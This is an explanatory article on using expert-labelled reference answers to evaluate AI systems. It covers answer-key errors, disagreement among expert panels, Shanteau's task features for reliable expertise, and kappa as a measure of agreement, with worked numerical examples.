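# Expert-Labelled Ground Truth for Evaluating AI Where Experts Disagree

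## What an expert-labelled reference answer is

An expert-labelled reference answer is an answer, grade or probability that a human expert provides and evaluators use to score an AI system. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a program can find pneumonia on chest X-rays. Before anyone can count the program's mistakes, someone, usually one or more radiologists, has to decide which X-rays show pneumonia. Each decision is a label. A collection of labelled cases is a test set, or a benchmark if many developers use it to compare systems. Whatever the evaluation treats as correct is called ground truth. The term often suggests more certainty than there is, because ground truth may be a laboratory result or only the opinion of three radiologists out of five.

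Expert labels take a lot of work to produce. In medicine, a single label can require a physician to read a patient's chart and work out an answer, so test sets labelled entirely by physicians tend to be small, according to *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025).

### The forms a label takes

The simplest label is an exam key. MedQA-USMLE, a widely used benchmark, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing examination, each with one recorded answer. A system's score is the share of questions on which it picks that answer. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve language models the questions from MedQA and two similar medical sets, and the models averaged 82.3%. When they hid the answer choices and used a model grader (a language model that grades other systems' outputs) to decide whether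 each free-text reply matched the key, the average fell to 50.9%. The questions and key were the same both times, so even with an exam key, the score depends a good deal on how evaluators present the questions and grade the replies.

Medical images rarely come with a known correct answer, so evaluators often ask a panel of experts for one. For the CheXpert test set, five radiologists independently marked each of 500 chest X-rays for a list of findings, such as an enlarged heart. The answer that most of them chose, called the majority label, became the reference answer. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses this test set. Other projects use adjudication. In a large German mammogram dataset, two doctors read each image, and a further opinion settles the case when they differ.

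Turning a panel diagnosis into a score takes some care when the disease is rare. Say a panel finds disease on 10 of 100 X-rays. A program that always answers "no disease" is right 90% of the time and useless. Evaluators therefore also compute precision (the share of the program's alarms that the panel confirms) and recall (the share of the panel's positive cases that the program catches), and combine them as

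$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A program that raises 12 alarms, 8 of them confirmed, has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.73. The program that never raises an alarm gets an F1 of 0. All these counts depend on the panel's votes. When five radiologists vote, a "false alarm" is a case that the program flagged but at least three of them did not.

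For open-ended answers, such as advice to a patient, experts write a rubric: a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, each criterion carries up to 10 points, harmful or misleading content can cost up to 10, and the score is the sum. The scheme in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) instead divides 100 points equally among the criteria for one aspect of the answer. On some aspects a criterion earns full credit if the answer meets it, half credit if it does so partly, nothing for an omission and minus one half for an error. One answer about follow-up care met one criterion out of seven, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored

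$$\frac{100}{7} \times (1 + 3 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 0) = 35.71.$$

Without partial credit, the same answer would have scored 14.29. The medical content is identical in both cases, so the difference in score comes only from the rubric designer's choice to give partial credit.

Experts can also choose between two outputs instead of grading them. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected real work tasks from 44 occupations and asked professionals to compare an AI system's deliverable with a human professional's, without telling them which was which. The main score is the share of comparisons that the AI system wins or ties. Counting ties can change the result considerably. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts judging accuracy preferred OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to the specialist tool OpenEvidence in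 14.7% of comparisons and OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0%, with no winner in the remaining 40% or so. GPT-5.5's result is therefore 14.7% if only wins count, but 55% if ties are included.

When evaluators compare many systems, they often convert such choices into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. A system rated $D$ points above another is expected to win $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$ of their comparisons. In Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026), a lead of nearly 150 points corresponds to winning about 70% of the time. The formula is the same whether the judge is an expert or a model.

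Finally, the label can be a probability. If an expert puts the chance of an event at 70% and an AI system puts it at 60%, the evaluator scores the system by the squared difference, $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Labels of exactly this kind are uncommon in AI testing, but ER-Reason has something similar. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) describes it as a test built on real emergency-department notes. Some of its questions are about how a belief should change given new information, with emergency physicians' judgements as the reference.

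### Outcome, proof or opinion

Suppose the event in that forecast does not happen. Scored against the outcome, the AI system's error is $0.6^2 = 0.36$ and the expert's is $0.7^2 = 0.49$, so the system did better than the expert whose opinion was used to mark it down. For every form of label above, ground truth fixed by an outcome differs in this way from ground truth that is only expert opinion. A proof can play the same role as an outcome. For example, 17 is provably odd, whatever a panel of mathematicians might say.

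The quality of a reply to someone in emotional distress is clearly a matter of opinion. As one expert in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) said, "There's no blood test for a good response." The study had experts rate AI systems' replies on mental health after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scale. On boundaries, meaning what an AI must disclaim, one expert gave 92% of the replies a 2, while another spread her scores over 3, 4 and 5. The study attributes the difference to clinical philosophy and found no sign that anyone had misread the instructions.

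Many benchmarks are a mixture. In physics, for example, a derivation fixes the answer to a well-posed problem, whatever anyone believes, but the answer in the key is the one that a particular expert wrote down, and experts make mistakes. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. Of 308 cases that they classified as errors of some kind, 194 came from a flawed question or key, 95 from a grader that rejected a correct answer, and only 19 from the model under test. In one flawed question, the author asked for the energy of a magnetic system without stating which of two conventions to use, though they presumably had one in mind. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

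Answer keys for much easier questions also contain mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports two wrong keys among 25 multiple-choice items from a high-school statistics exam. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), an expert found mathematics keys that treated percentage growth as linear. Question writers often catch such errors only when something makes them recheck their work. Contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) had to write out a full solution, and in several cases this exposed a mistake in their own answer. Many also revised questions, and sometimes answers, after reading AI models' replies.

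The statistics team reviewed only questions that almost every model had "failed". For four of the six physics benchmarks, the audit by Ansari and colleagues covered only questions that one leading model had failed on every attempt. This method misses wrong keys that happen to match a model's wrong answer, so such audits are good evidence that keys contain errors but weaker evidence of how many.

### Consistency, agreement and validity

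The value of a label depends on three properties. Consistency is how often one expert gives the same judgement when shown the same case again. Agreement is how often different experts give the same judgement on a case. Validity is how closely a judgement matches the fact or outcome it is about.

In an invented example, five experts look at five scans and say whether each shows cancer. Some weeks later, they see the same scans again without knowing it. A biopsy afterwards settles each case.

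| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Same answer twice | Readings that match the biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biopsy** | cancer | none | cancer | cancer | none | | |
| Expert A | yes, yes | no, no | no, no | no, no | no, no | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Expert B | yes, yes | no, no | no, no | no, no | no, no | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Expert C | yes, yes | no, no | no, no | no, no | no, no | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
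| Expert D | yes, yes | no, no | yes, yes | no, no | no, no | 5 of 5 | 8 of 10 |
| Expert E | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no | no, no | no, no | 2 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| **Majority label, first reading** | yes | no | no | no | no | | 3 of 5 |

Expert E contradicts herself on three cases. Whatever the biopsies show, one of her two answers in each of those cases must be wrong, so at least three of her ten readings are wrong and her validity cannot exceed 70%. In general, an expert who changes her answer on a share $d$ of cases can be right on at most $1 - d/2$ of her readings, so inconsistency limits validity. E's changes also reduce agreement across all ten pairs of experts, from 88% on the first readings to 76% on the second, although A, B, C and D did not change a single answer.

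Disagreement between experts sets a similar limit. If two experts give different answers to a case that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. *A rubric-based controlled comparison* cites ER-Reason's finding that physicians scoring final diagnoses gave exactly the same score 52.6% of the time. If each case had one right score, two physicians who agreed that often could be right, on average, at most about 76% of the time.

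Consistency and agreement are necessary for a whole panel to be highly valid, but they are not sufficient. Experts A, B and C are always consistent and agree with one another on everything, yet they miss two cancers out of three. On case 4, all five experts give the same answer twice, and all ten readings are wrong. Perhaps the tumour does not show on this kind of scan, or the experts all learned from the same textbook.

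Using the majority label as the reference answer here ranks AI systems and experts in the reverse order of their accuracy against the biopsy. A system that matches the biopsy on every case scores 60%, Expert D, the best of the five experts, scores 80%, and a system that imitates Expert A scores 100%.

The biopsy row shows what went wrong. Where ground truth is only opinion, there is no such row, and Expert D just looks out of step on case 3. An evaluator can then observe only consistency and agreement. (Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance matches, or, for numerical ratings, as an intraclass correlation.) Measuring either one requires more than one label per case. As Elangovan and colleagues point out, when a test set has only one expert's answer per case, the disagreement is still there but unmeasured. The psychologist James Shanteau looked at the task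 itself and asked whether it lets reliable expertise develop at all.

### Why errors in the key matter now

When AI systems were much worse than experts, a few bad labels hardly mattered. In 2022 a leading model scored 60.2% on MedQA, and no plausible number of errors in the answer key could have made it appear as accurate as a doctor. But in Nananukul and Kejriwal's 2026 comparison, the best models scored 94.7%, against 87.0% for human experts, and the top four were within 0.7 points of one another.

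At that level, some apparent model errors may be errors in the answer key. Across the four medical benchmarks in the study, all twelve models missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer, which was not the one in the key. A newer model, which the researchers used as an auditor, judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous on 65 of the 107. No clinician checked those verdicts, and models with similar training data can share a mistake. Questions that every model misses lower all scores equally, but questions on which the leading models differ can change the ranking. The auditor faulted the key on 60 of the 445 questions of this second kind. Those 60 are about 2% of the full set, and only 1.5 points separated the first model from the fourth. Even so, removing all 125 suspect questions left the ranking of the twelve models unchanged.

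The physics benchmarks held up less well. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were a quarter of a point apart before the audit. After the physicists removed flawed questions and corrected the grading, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because only 116 of the 202 questions remained. On another benchmark, PHYBench, the same model moved from last of three to first, by a small margin. Most of the problem there was an automatic grader that gave no credit for correct answers written in an algebraically different form, so scores can be wrong even when the answer key is right.

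Much professional work can't be checked by redoing a derivation, as the physicists' work could, and AI systems have now passed the experts there too. The best model in the first GDPval results won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with professionals' work. A later conference poster for *GDPval* reported roughly 74% for the top model, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% in April 2026. Yet in the original study, two experts judging the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) describes the same problem in diagnosis. Experts often differed from one another more than the AI models differed from the expert consensus, so a model's score could vary significantly depending on which expert was used as the benchmark.

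## Which tasks produce reliable experts

By the early 1990s, psychologists had two seemingly contradictory bodies of research on experts. Decision researchers had found that experts rely on mental shortcuts and make systematic mistakes. Cognitive scientists had found experts to be competent, and different from novices in nearly every way they examined. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that both groups were right about the experts they had studied, but had studied different kinds. Decision researchers had mostly picked people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly picked people who work on stable problems, such as physicists.

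The early work on each side fits this account. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* traces the sceptical tradition to a 1954 review by the psychologist Paul Meehl of about 20 studies that compared human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The forecasts included how well students would do and whether patients would become violent. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. The admiring tradition grew out of research on chess. By one estimate, a chess master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces and can therefore find a good move without working through every alternative.

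In Shanteau's theory, a competent expert needs enough knowledge of the field, the psychological traits that go with expertise, the cognitive skills to make tough decisions, good decision strategies, and a task with suitable characteristics. Shanteau thought that earlier research had neglected the task. Careful recruiting of expert labellers only helps with the first four, which belong to the person. If nobody has had the chance to learn a task, a better-qualified expert won't be much better at it.

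### Shanteau's ten pairs

In the evidence Shanteau reviewed, physicists, mathematicians, astronomers, chess masters, test pilots, accountants, insurance analysts, photo interpreters, grain inspectors, soil judges and livestock judges performed well. Psychiatrists, clinical psychologists, court judges, intelligence analysts, stockbrokers, personnel selectors and college admissions officers performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. Shanteau then identified ten pairs of task features that separate good performance from poor. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

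| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static stimuli | Changing stimuli | A soil sample stays the same while the judge examines it. A share price moves while the analyst is still working. |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour | An astronomer classifies a star. A personnel selector guesses how an applicant will act at work. |
| Experts agree on the stimuli | Experts disagree on the stimuli | Two chess masters see the same position. Two psychiatrists may pick different symptoms out of the same interview. |
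| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems | Tomorrow's temperature is easier to predict than next year's share price. |
| Some errors expected | Few errors expected | People expect a weather forecaster to be wrong now and then. They are less forgiving of a court judge. |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks | A grain inspector grades similar samples all day. An intelligence analyst may meet a given kind of crisis once. |
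| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable | A test pilot finds out at once whether a manoeuvre worked. An admissions officer never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only | A laboratory can measure the clay in a soil sample. No laboratory test settles most psychiatric diagnoses. |
| Problem decomposable | Problem not decomposable | An accountant can check a balance sheet line by line. A judgement of someone's character doesn't divide so neatly. |
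| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare | An insurance analyst has mortality tables. A therapist deciding what to say next has nothing comparable. |

The pair about errors is the least obvious. A plausible explanation is that people who can admit mistakes learn from them, while people who expect punishment for one kind of mistake avoid that kind. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, gives the example of defensive medicine, in which doctors who want to avoid lawsuits tend to over-diagnose. Practices like this can leave experts more biased than non-experts. If such a doctor labels a test set, the labels will probably also be biased towards over-diagnosis.

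Experts can still do well on a task that doesn't break into parts. In two experiments with tasks of this kind, *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) found that intuition worked better, relative to deliberate analysis, among people with high expertise. Such an expert might give a good overall grade but do badly on a rubric that requires ten separate grades.

### Consistency and agreement by profession

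Shanteau also collected correlations that measure how reliable different professionals' judgements are. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of judgements rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Some of the figures for consistency come from his later papers, as Feldon reports them in *Expertise*.

| Profession | Consistency (same expert, same case again) | Agreement (different experts, same case) |
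|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | .98 | |
| Livestock judges, rating pigs for breeding | .96 | .50 |
| Pathologists | .50 | .55 |
| Stockbrokers | .40 | below .40 |
| Clinical psychologists | | below .40 |

Several studies of auditors found more agreement than among these pathologists, stockbrokers and psychologists.

The livestock judges are the most interesting row. If experts disagreed only because each of them made random slips, the correlation between experts A and B could be as high as

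$$r_{AB} = \sqrt{r_{AA} \times r_{BB}},$$

where $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$ are their correlations with their own earlier judgements. For two typical livestock judges, that is .96. The actual figure was .50, so random slips explain very little of the disagreement. Each judge has a steady idea of what makes a good breeding pig, and the ideas differ. Asking one judge to rate each pig five times would make almost no difference to the labels, but replacing the judge could change them a lot.

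For the pathologists, the same formula gives a ceiling of .50, below the reported agreement of .55. The two figures probably describe different judgements, or one is off by chance, since the agreement figure comes from only three pathologists. All the numbers in the table are best taken as rough.

Low agreement limits validity here too. If the experts' judgments in a large panel correlate with one another at $r$ on average, their average correlation with the truth can't exceed $\sqrt{r}$, whatever the truth is. When $r$ is .50 the limit is .71, and when $r$ is .40 it is .63. Ratings that correlate .71 with the true breeding quality of pigs account for half of the variation in it.

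Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment that shows how inconsistency makes experts less accurate. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality test profiles whether 861 patients, who already had independent diagnoses, were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that estimated how much weight the clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, then tested both on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. Since it contained only the clinician's own habits, its advantage must have come from applying them the same way every time.

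High agreement can also be misleading. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu modelled the correlation between two judges mathematically and found that a central factor is how strongly the cues (the pieces of information about a case) correlate with one another. If every sign on a scan points the same way, radiologists will agree however they weigh the signs. A test set full of easy cases can therefore make a panel look more reliable than it would be on hard ones.

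Psychologists disagree about what low reliability means for a profession. Shanteau did not think it rules out expertise, because experts may see several valid routes to the same goal, or the science in their field may be so undeveloped that they have to rely partly on personal judgement. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist who wrote a critical book on psychotherapy in 1994, argued that expertise exists only where training and experience make people more reliable and more successful. He read the evidence as showing that licensed therapists were no better at helping clients than laypeople with minimal training. The two views have much the same practical result for someone building a test set, because if two clinicians disagree, a key with one answer per case will mark one of them wrong even if both approaches are valid.

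### A predictable environment and a chance to learn it

In 2009, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed two conditions for reliable expert intuition. The environment must contain cues that really do go with particular outcomes, and the expert must have had the opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. These conditions follow from Herbert Simon's view, which both researchers accepted, that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings a stored memory to mind, and the memory supplies the answer. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the flaws of intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions work remarkably well, so they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

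Nursing in neonatal intensive care meets both conditions. Researchers found that some nurses could tell a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Picking individual shares fails the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's performance, the price would already reflect it.

Feedback does not help people become experts when a task has no pattern to learn. Waters and Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, give the example of a roulette wheel. Every spin gives the gambler immediate and accurate feedback, but the spins are unrelated, so even a lifetime of practice teaches only false patterns. Feedback can also mislead when the environment is orderly. An early twentieth-century physician seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid.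 He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them himself, and their illness seemed to confirm his predictions.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that experts' confidence is an unreliable guide to whether their judgements are valid. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell how each would do. He still felt sure after statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no validity. An evaluator who keeps only the labels that experts feel sure about may therefore not end up with a much better answer key.

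Skill can also be very narrow. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud much less well. Readers therefore learn little about a test set from the fact that experienced auditors labelled it, unless they also know which auditing tasks the labels involve.

### Learnable tasks, and tasks that experts really do

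The psychologists Fergus Bolger and George Wright added a condition that is particularly relevant to AI evaluation. Their 1994 review found that experts performed well in six studies and poorly in nine. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) explains the difference by two properties of the task. A task has *learnability* if experts can improve at it, because they have objective data and models or get usable feedback. It has *ecological validity* if it lies within the experts' professional experience and lets them answer in a familiar form. Bolger and Wright expected experts to perform well only when both are high.

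Ecological validity matters because expertise travels badly. *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise* describes an experiment in which professionals did a task with the same logic as one they were skilled at, but without the familiar context. Their performance plummeted. Many labelling jobs resemble the unfamiliar version. A psychiatrist who talks to patients all week may have no practice at giving a chatbot transcript a score from 1 to 5. Even the form of the answer can make a difference. When Wright and colleagues had 36 students forecast short-term events, 29 were better calibrated with probabilities than with odds. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.)

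Learnability is harder to arrange. In a 2002 study, Wright and colleagues asked life insurance underwriters and students to estimate how likely people are to encounter various dangers and how often each one kills. The chief underwriter said that judging how often each danger kills was the essence of his job. But the students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters', and both groups' estimates were too high. The underwriters did better when they compared two dangers and said how many times deadlier one was, though they made the same kind of error as the students.

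Wright and colleagues blame the lack of feedback. An underwriter's mistake may not be discovered until a customer dies 20 years into a 25-year policy. Meanwhile, senior underwriters assess trainees by how closely their judgements match the seniors' own. This training should produce high agreement whether or not the seniors are right.

Bolger and Wright (2016), in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future*, note that short-range forecasts with good data and stable conditions hardly need expert judgement. People turn to experts when the horizon is long, data are scarce or conditions are changing, which is when experts have had the least chance to learn. Similarly, AI evaluators would not need experts if every case in a test set had a known outcome. Expert labels look most useful when experts have learned from many cases with known outcomes and then label similar cases whose outcomes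 are unknown.

### How well the list holds up

One of Shanteau's ten pairs includes the condition that "experts agree on the stimuli". If this means that they reach the same diagnosis, the explanation is nearly circular, because that agreement is a large part of the reliability it should explain. The condition helps explain reliability only if it means that experts agree on what they are looking at, as two chess masters agree on where the pieces stand even when they prefer different moves. An evaluator can separate these two kinds of agreement by having radiologists first mark a suspicious area and then say whether it is cancer.

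Some professions on the list of good performers also fit it badly. Livestock judges are on it, yet their judgments correlate at only .50 with one another. Soil judges are also on it, though Gaeth and Shanteau found in 1984 that they used soil features that were irrelevant to the categories they were sorting the soil into. Objective soil tests are easy to get, so the judges could have corrected themselves. Bolger suggests that these features matter in other common soil tasks and that the judges looked at them out of habit. The underwriters' results are also hard to reconcile with listing insurance analysts as good performers.

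A bigger problem is that the pairs have no weights. Static stimuli can't be essential, because weather changes constantly and weather forecasters are still the most consistent experts in Shanteau's figures. For certain kinds of weather, American forecasters' probabilities were also more accurate than the available statistical methods. Quick feedback on a large number of forecasts seems to make up for the changing conditions. But feedback isn't always enough. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, and in one study they judged the frequency of certain hands no better than laypeople did, perhaps because they had no reason to pay attention.

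Counting the favourable characteristics would also ignore how they depend on one another. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. Repetition and feedback don't help anyone predict a roulette wheel, however many other favourable characteristics the task has. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions are therefore probably the better guide, with Shanteau's list used to help check whether a task meets them.

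It is also unclear how much of the difference between the good and poor professions comes from their tasks and how much from the standards researchers applied. Kahneman and Klein observe that admirers of experts usually compare them with other people in the profession, while sceptics compare them with the best available formula. A clinician can easily beat novices and still lose to the formula. If decision researchers compared psychologists with a formula and cognitive scientists compared physicists with other physicists, part of the contrast that Shanteau set out to explain comes from the choice of standard.

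Shanteau noted that fields move towards the favourable column as they improve. Waters and Gobet add that people can improve the feedback learners get, but they can't make an irregular environment regular. The neonatal nurses are an example of what is possible. Researchers questioned them closely about particular babies and identified the cues they used. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then turned the cues into a training programme for new nurses.

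To test the list properly, researchers would have to rate a range of tasks on the ten characteristics before measuring the experts' accuracy. *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains* (Thomas and Lawrence, 2018) gives a shorter list that overlaps with Shanteau's. It concludes that professions do badly where outcomes are hard to measure, feedback is poor and accurate assessment tools are missing. But the paper reviews task characteristics and doesn't report a new experiment, so it doesn't provide that test.

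*The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts* reports a controlled experiment that varied the task. On a moderately ill-structured problem, experts picked fewer but more informative pieces of information than novices, and their judgements were more accurate and varied less. The paper argues that the experts' advantage should be smaller at both extremes of problem structure. If so, on a task at the favourable end of Shanteau's list, a careful layperson may do nearly as well as a reliable expert for less money.

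Shanteau later moved away from general lists. *Expertise of Court Judges* (Shanteau and Dalgleish, 2010) argues that researchers should assess expert performance task by task instead of looking for characteristics that apply across all domains. This agrees with Kahneman and Klein's view that skill is narrow, and the list is most useful for labels when applied one task at a time.

### Three labelling tasks on the list

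Suppose developers want expert labels for three tests of AI systems. In the first, radiologists say whether a mammogram shows signs of cancer. In the second, clinicians grade a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user. In the third, political analysts give the probability that a war will break out between two countries within five years. The table shows roughly where each task falls. The entries are judgement calls, and someone else might change a few.

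| Favourable characteristic | Mammogram | Chatbot's reply | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static stimuli | yes | yes | no |
| About things, not behaviour | yes | no | no |
| Experts agree on the stimuli | partly | no | no |
| Predictable | partly | no | no |
| Some errors expected | partly | no | yes |
| Repetitive | yes | partly | no |
| Feedback available | partly | no | partly |
| Objective analysis available | yes | no | no |
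| Decomposable | yes | partly | partly |
| Decision aids common | yes | partly | no |

Radiologists should do fairly well on the mammograms. The image doesn't change while they study it, they read a great many of them, and a biopsy can show whether a suspicious area is cancer. But they can learn of a false alarm within weeks, while they may not learn of a missed tumour for a year or more, if at all. Their labels are therefore probably less reliable on subtle cancers than on obvious ones.

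The developers should also choose the form of the question carefully. A 1982 review of the medical literature on breast X-rays, which Wright and colleagues cite, found that physicians misunderstood how the probability of a positive test given cancer relates to the overall probabilities of cancer and of a positive test. Radiologists who are good at finding tumours may still be poor at estimating the probability that a patient has one.

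The list implies that experts will show low agreement on the overall quality of the chatbot's reply, which fits the disagreement among experts in the mental health study. Waters and Gobet, following Kahneman, note that therapists see at once how a patient responds in the session, but find it much harder to learn the long-term effect of treatment. A clinician grading a transcript may not get even this immediate feedback, because the transcript may not include the user's reaction to the reply, and in many tests the user is fictional.

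Using graders with more experience might not help much. Bolger describes a 1989 review of over fifty comparisons between clinical psychologists and novices, in which training made judgements more accurate but years of experience made almost no difference. None of those studies was about chatbots, but they give little reason to pay extra for experience. Splitting the question into parts would probably help more. Clinicians are likely to agree on whether a reply gave a crisis line or asked about immediate danger, even if they disagree about how warm it should have been.

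Forecasting the war is the hardest of the three tasks for the experts. Kahneman and Klein treat long-term political forecasting as close to impossible, since the experts in the best-known study did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Waters and Gobet mention the war in Ukraine, where forecasters had too few comparable cases to learn how Vladimir Putin would act. Forecasting the next month should be easier than forecasting the next five years, but it would still involve a rare event and the decisions of a few people.

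With one point for each "yes" and half a point for each "partly", the mammogram scores 8, the chatbot's reply 2.5 and the war 2. The last two are about equally unsuitable for expert labels by this count, but they are very different for an evaluator. In five years, everyone will know whether the war broke out, and the developers can then score the AI system's forecast without the analysts' opinions. The chatbot's reply may never have an outcome to score it against. Even if the user was real and survived, that wouldn't establish that the reply was good.

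## Measuring expert reliability without knowing the truth

When no outcome will ever settle a case, as with the chatbot's reply, an evaluator can still collect more than one label per case and measure agreement and consistency. Several statistics can each summarize these labels in a single number. These numbers are simple to compute but easy to misread, mostly because they depend on the cases as well as the experts.

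### Kappa

The obvious measure of agreement, the share of cases on which two experts give the same answer, includes matches that happen by chance. Two raters who each answer "no" 80% of the time, without looking at the cases, will both say "no" on 64% of them and both say "yes" on 4%, for a total of 68%. The statistics teaching text *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an example in which two observers also agree on 68% of subjects, although their ratings are unrelated.

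Kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, subtracts this luck. Suppose two experts sort chatbot replies into harmful and harmless. The first calls a share $h_1$ of them harmful and the second a share $h_2$. If their answers had nothing to do with each other, they would match on a share

$$p_e = h_1 h_2 + (1 - h_1)(1 - h_2).$$

Let $p_o$ be the share on which they actually match. They have beaten chance by $p_o - p_e$, and the most they could have beaten it by is $1 - p_e$. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

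$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 if the experts always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often.

In the table below, two experts label 100 replies in each of two invented test sets. They disagree on six replies both times.

| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 47 | 2 |
| Both say harmless | 47 | 92 |
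| Only the first says harmful | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second says harmful | 3 | 3 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| **Kappa** | **.88** | **.37** |

In the skewed set, each expert calls only 5% of the replies harmful, so they would agree on 90.5% of the replies by chance. They actually agree on 94%, which is 3.5 points above chance out of a possible 9.5.

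### When one answer is rare

In a more extreme case, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) had two raters check 100 edited texts to see whether each edit had changed the intended feature. One rater said yes every time and the other said yes 98 times, so they agreed on 98% of the texts. Kappa was still exactly 0, because someone who always said yes without reading the texts would also have matched the second rater 98% of the time.

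The same problem arose with medical experts in *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Two vascular surgeons graded how well 110 chatbot answers to patients' questions followed clinical guidelines, on a scale from 0 to 2. They gave the same grade to 98.2% of the answers, yet kappa was only .49. After a senior surgeon settled the differences, 107 of the 110 answers had the top grade.

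The published figures fit a simple pattern. Both surgeons gave a 1 to the same answer, each gave a 1 to one further answer that the other thought deserved a 2, and they gave a 2 to everything else. If one surgeon had changed a single grade, kappa could have risen to .80 or fallen to −.01. The 95% confidence interval is accordingly almost useless, running from −.02 to 1.00. On another scale in the same study, which counts whether an answer gives details such as its author and date, the surgeons matched less often, on 89.1% of answers, and kappa was .90. (Both figures are weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses, so they are not strictly comparable.)

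Kappa can be high even when one rating is rare, provided there are enough of the rare cases and the experts agree on them. *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had five clinicians judge whether each of 252 chatbot answers about diabetic kidney disease was safe. A majority called 30 of them unsafe, and kappa, in a version for more than two raters, was .85. By a rough calculation, any two of these clinicians matched on about 97% of the answers, slightly less often than the surgeons did, but they had 30 unsafe answers to agree on, while the surgeons had only three imperfect ones.

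In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti called it a paradox that experts can agree on nearly every item and still have a low kappa. This seems less paradoxical when we account for the experts' accuracy. Suppose two raters each classify 95% of harmful replies and 95% of harmless replies correctly, and make their mistakes independently. We would expect them to agree on 90.5% of replies regardless of how many are harmful, but their kappa would be 0.81 if half the replies were harmful and about 0.14 if only 1% were.

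| Share of replies that are harmful | Raw agreement | Kappa | Share of a rater's "harmful" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | .81 | 95% |
| 5% | 90.5% | .45 | 50% |
| 1% | 90.5% | .14 | 16% |

The raters are equally skilled in all three rows, so kappa is a poor measure of expert skill unless the experts have judged a similar mix of cases. It is a much better measure of label quality. In the last row, about five out of six "harmful" labels are wrong, which matters to anyone who plans to use them as reference answers.

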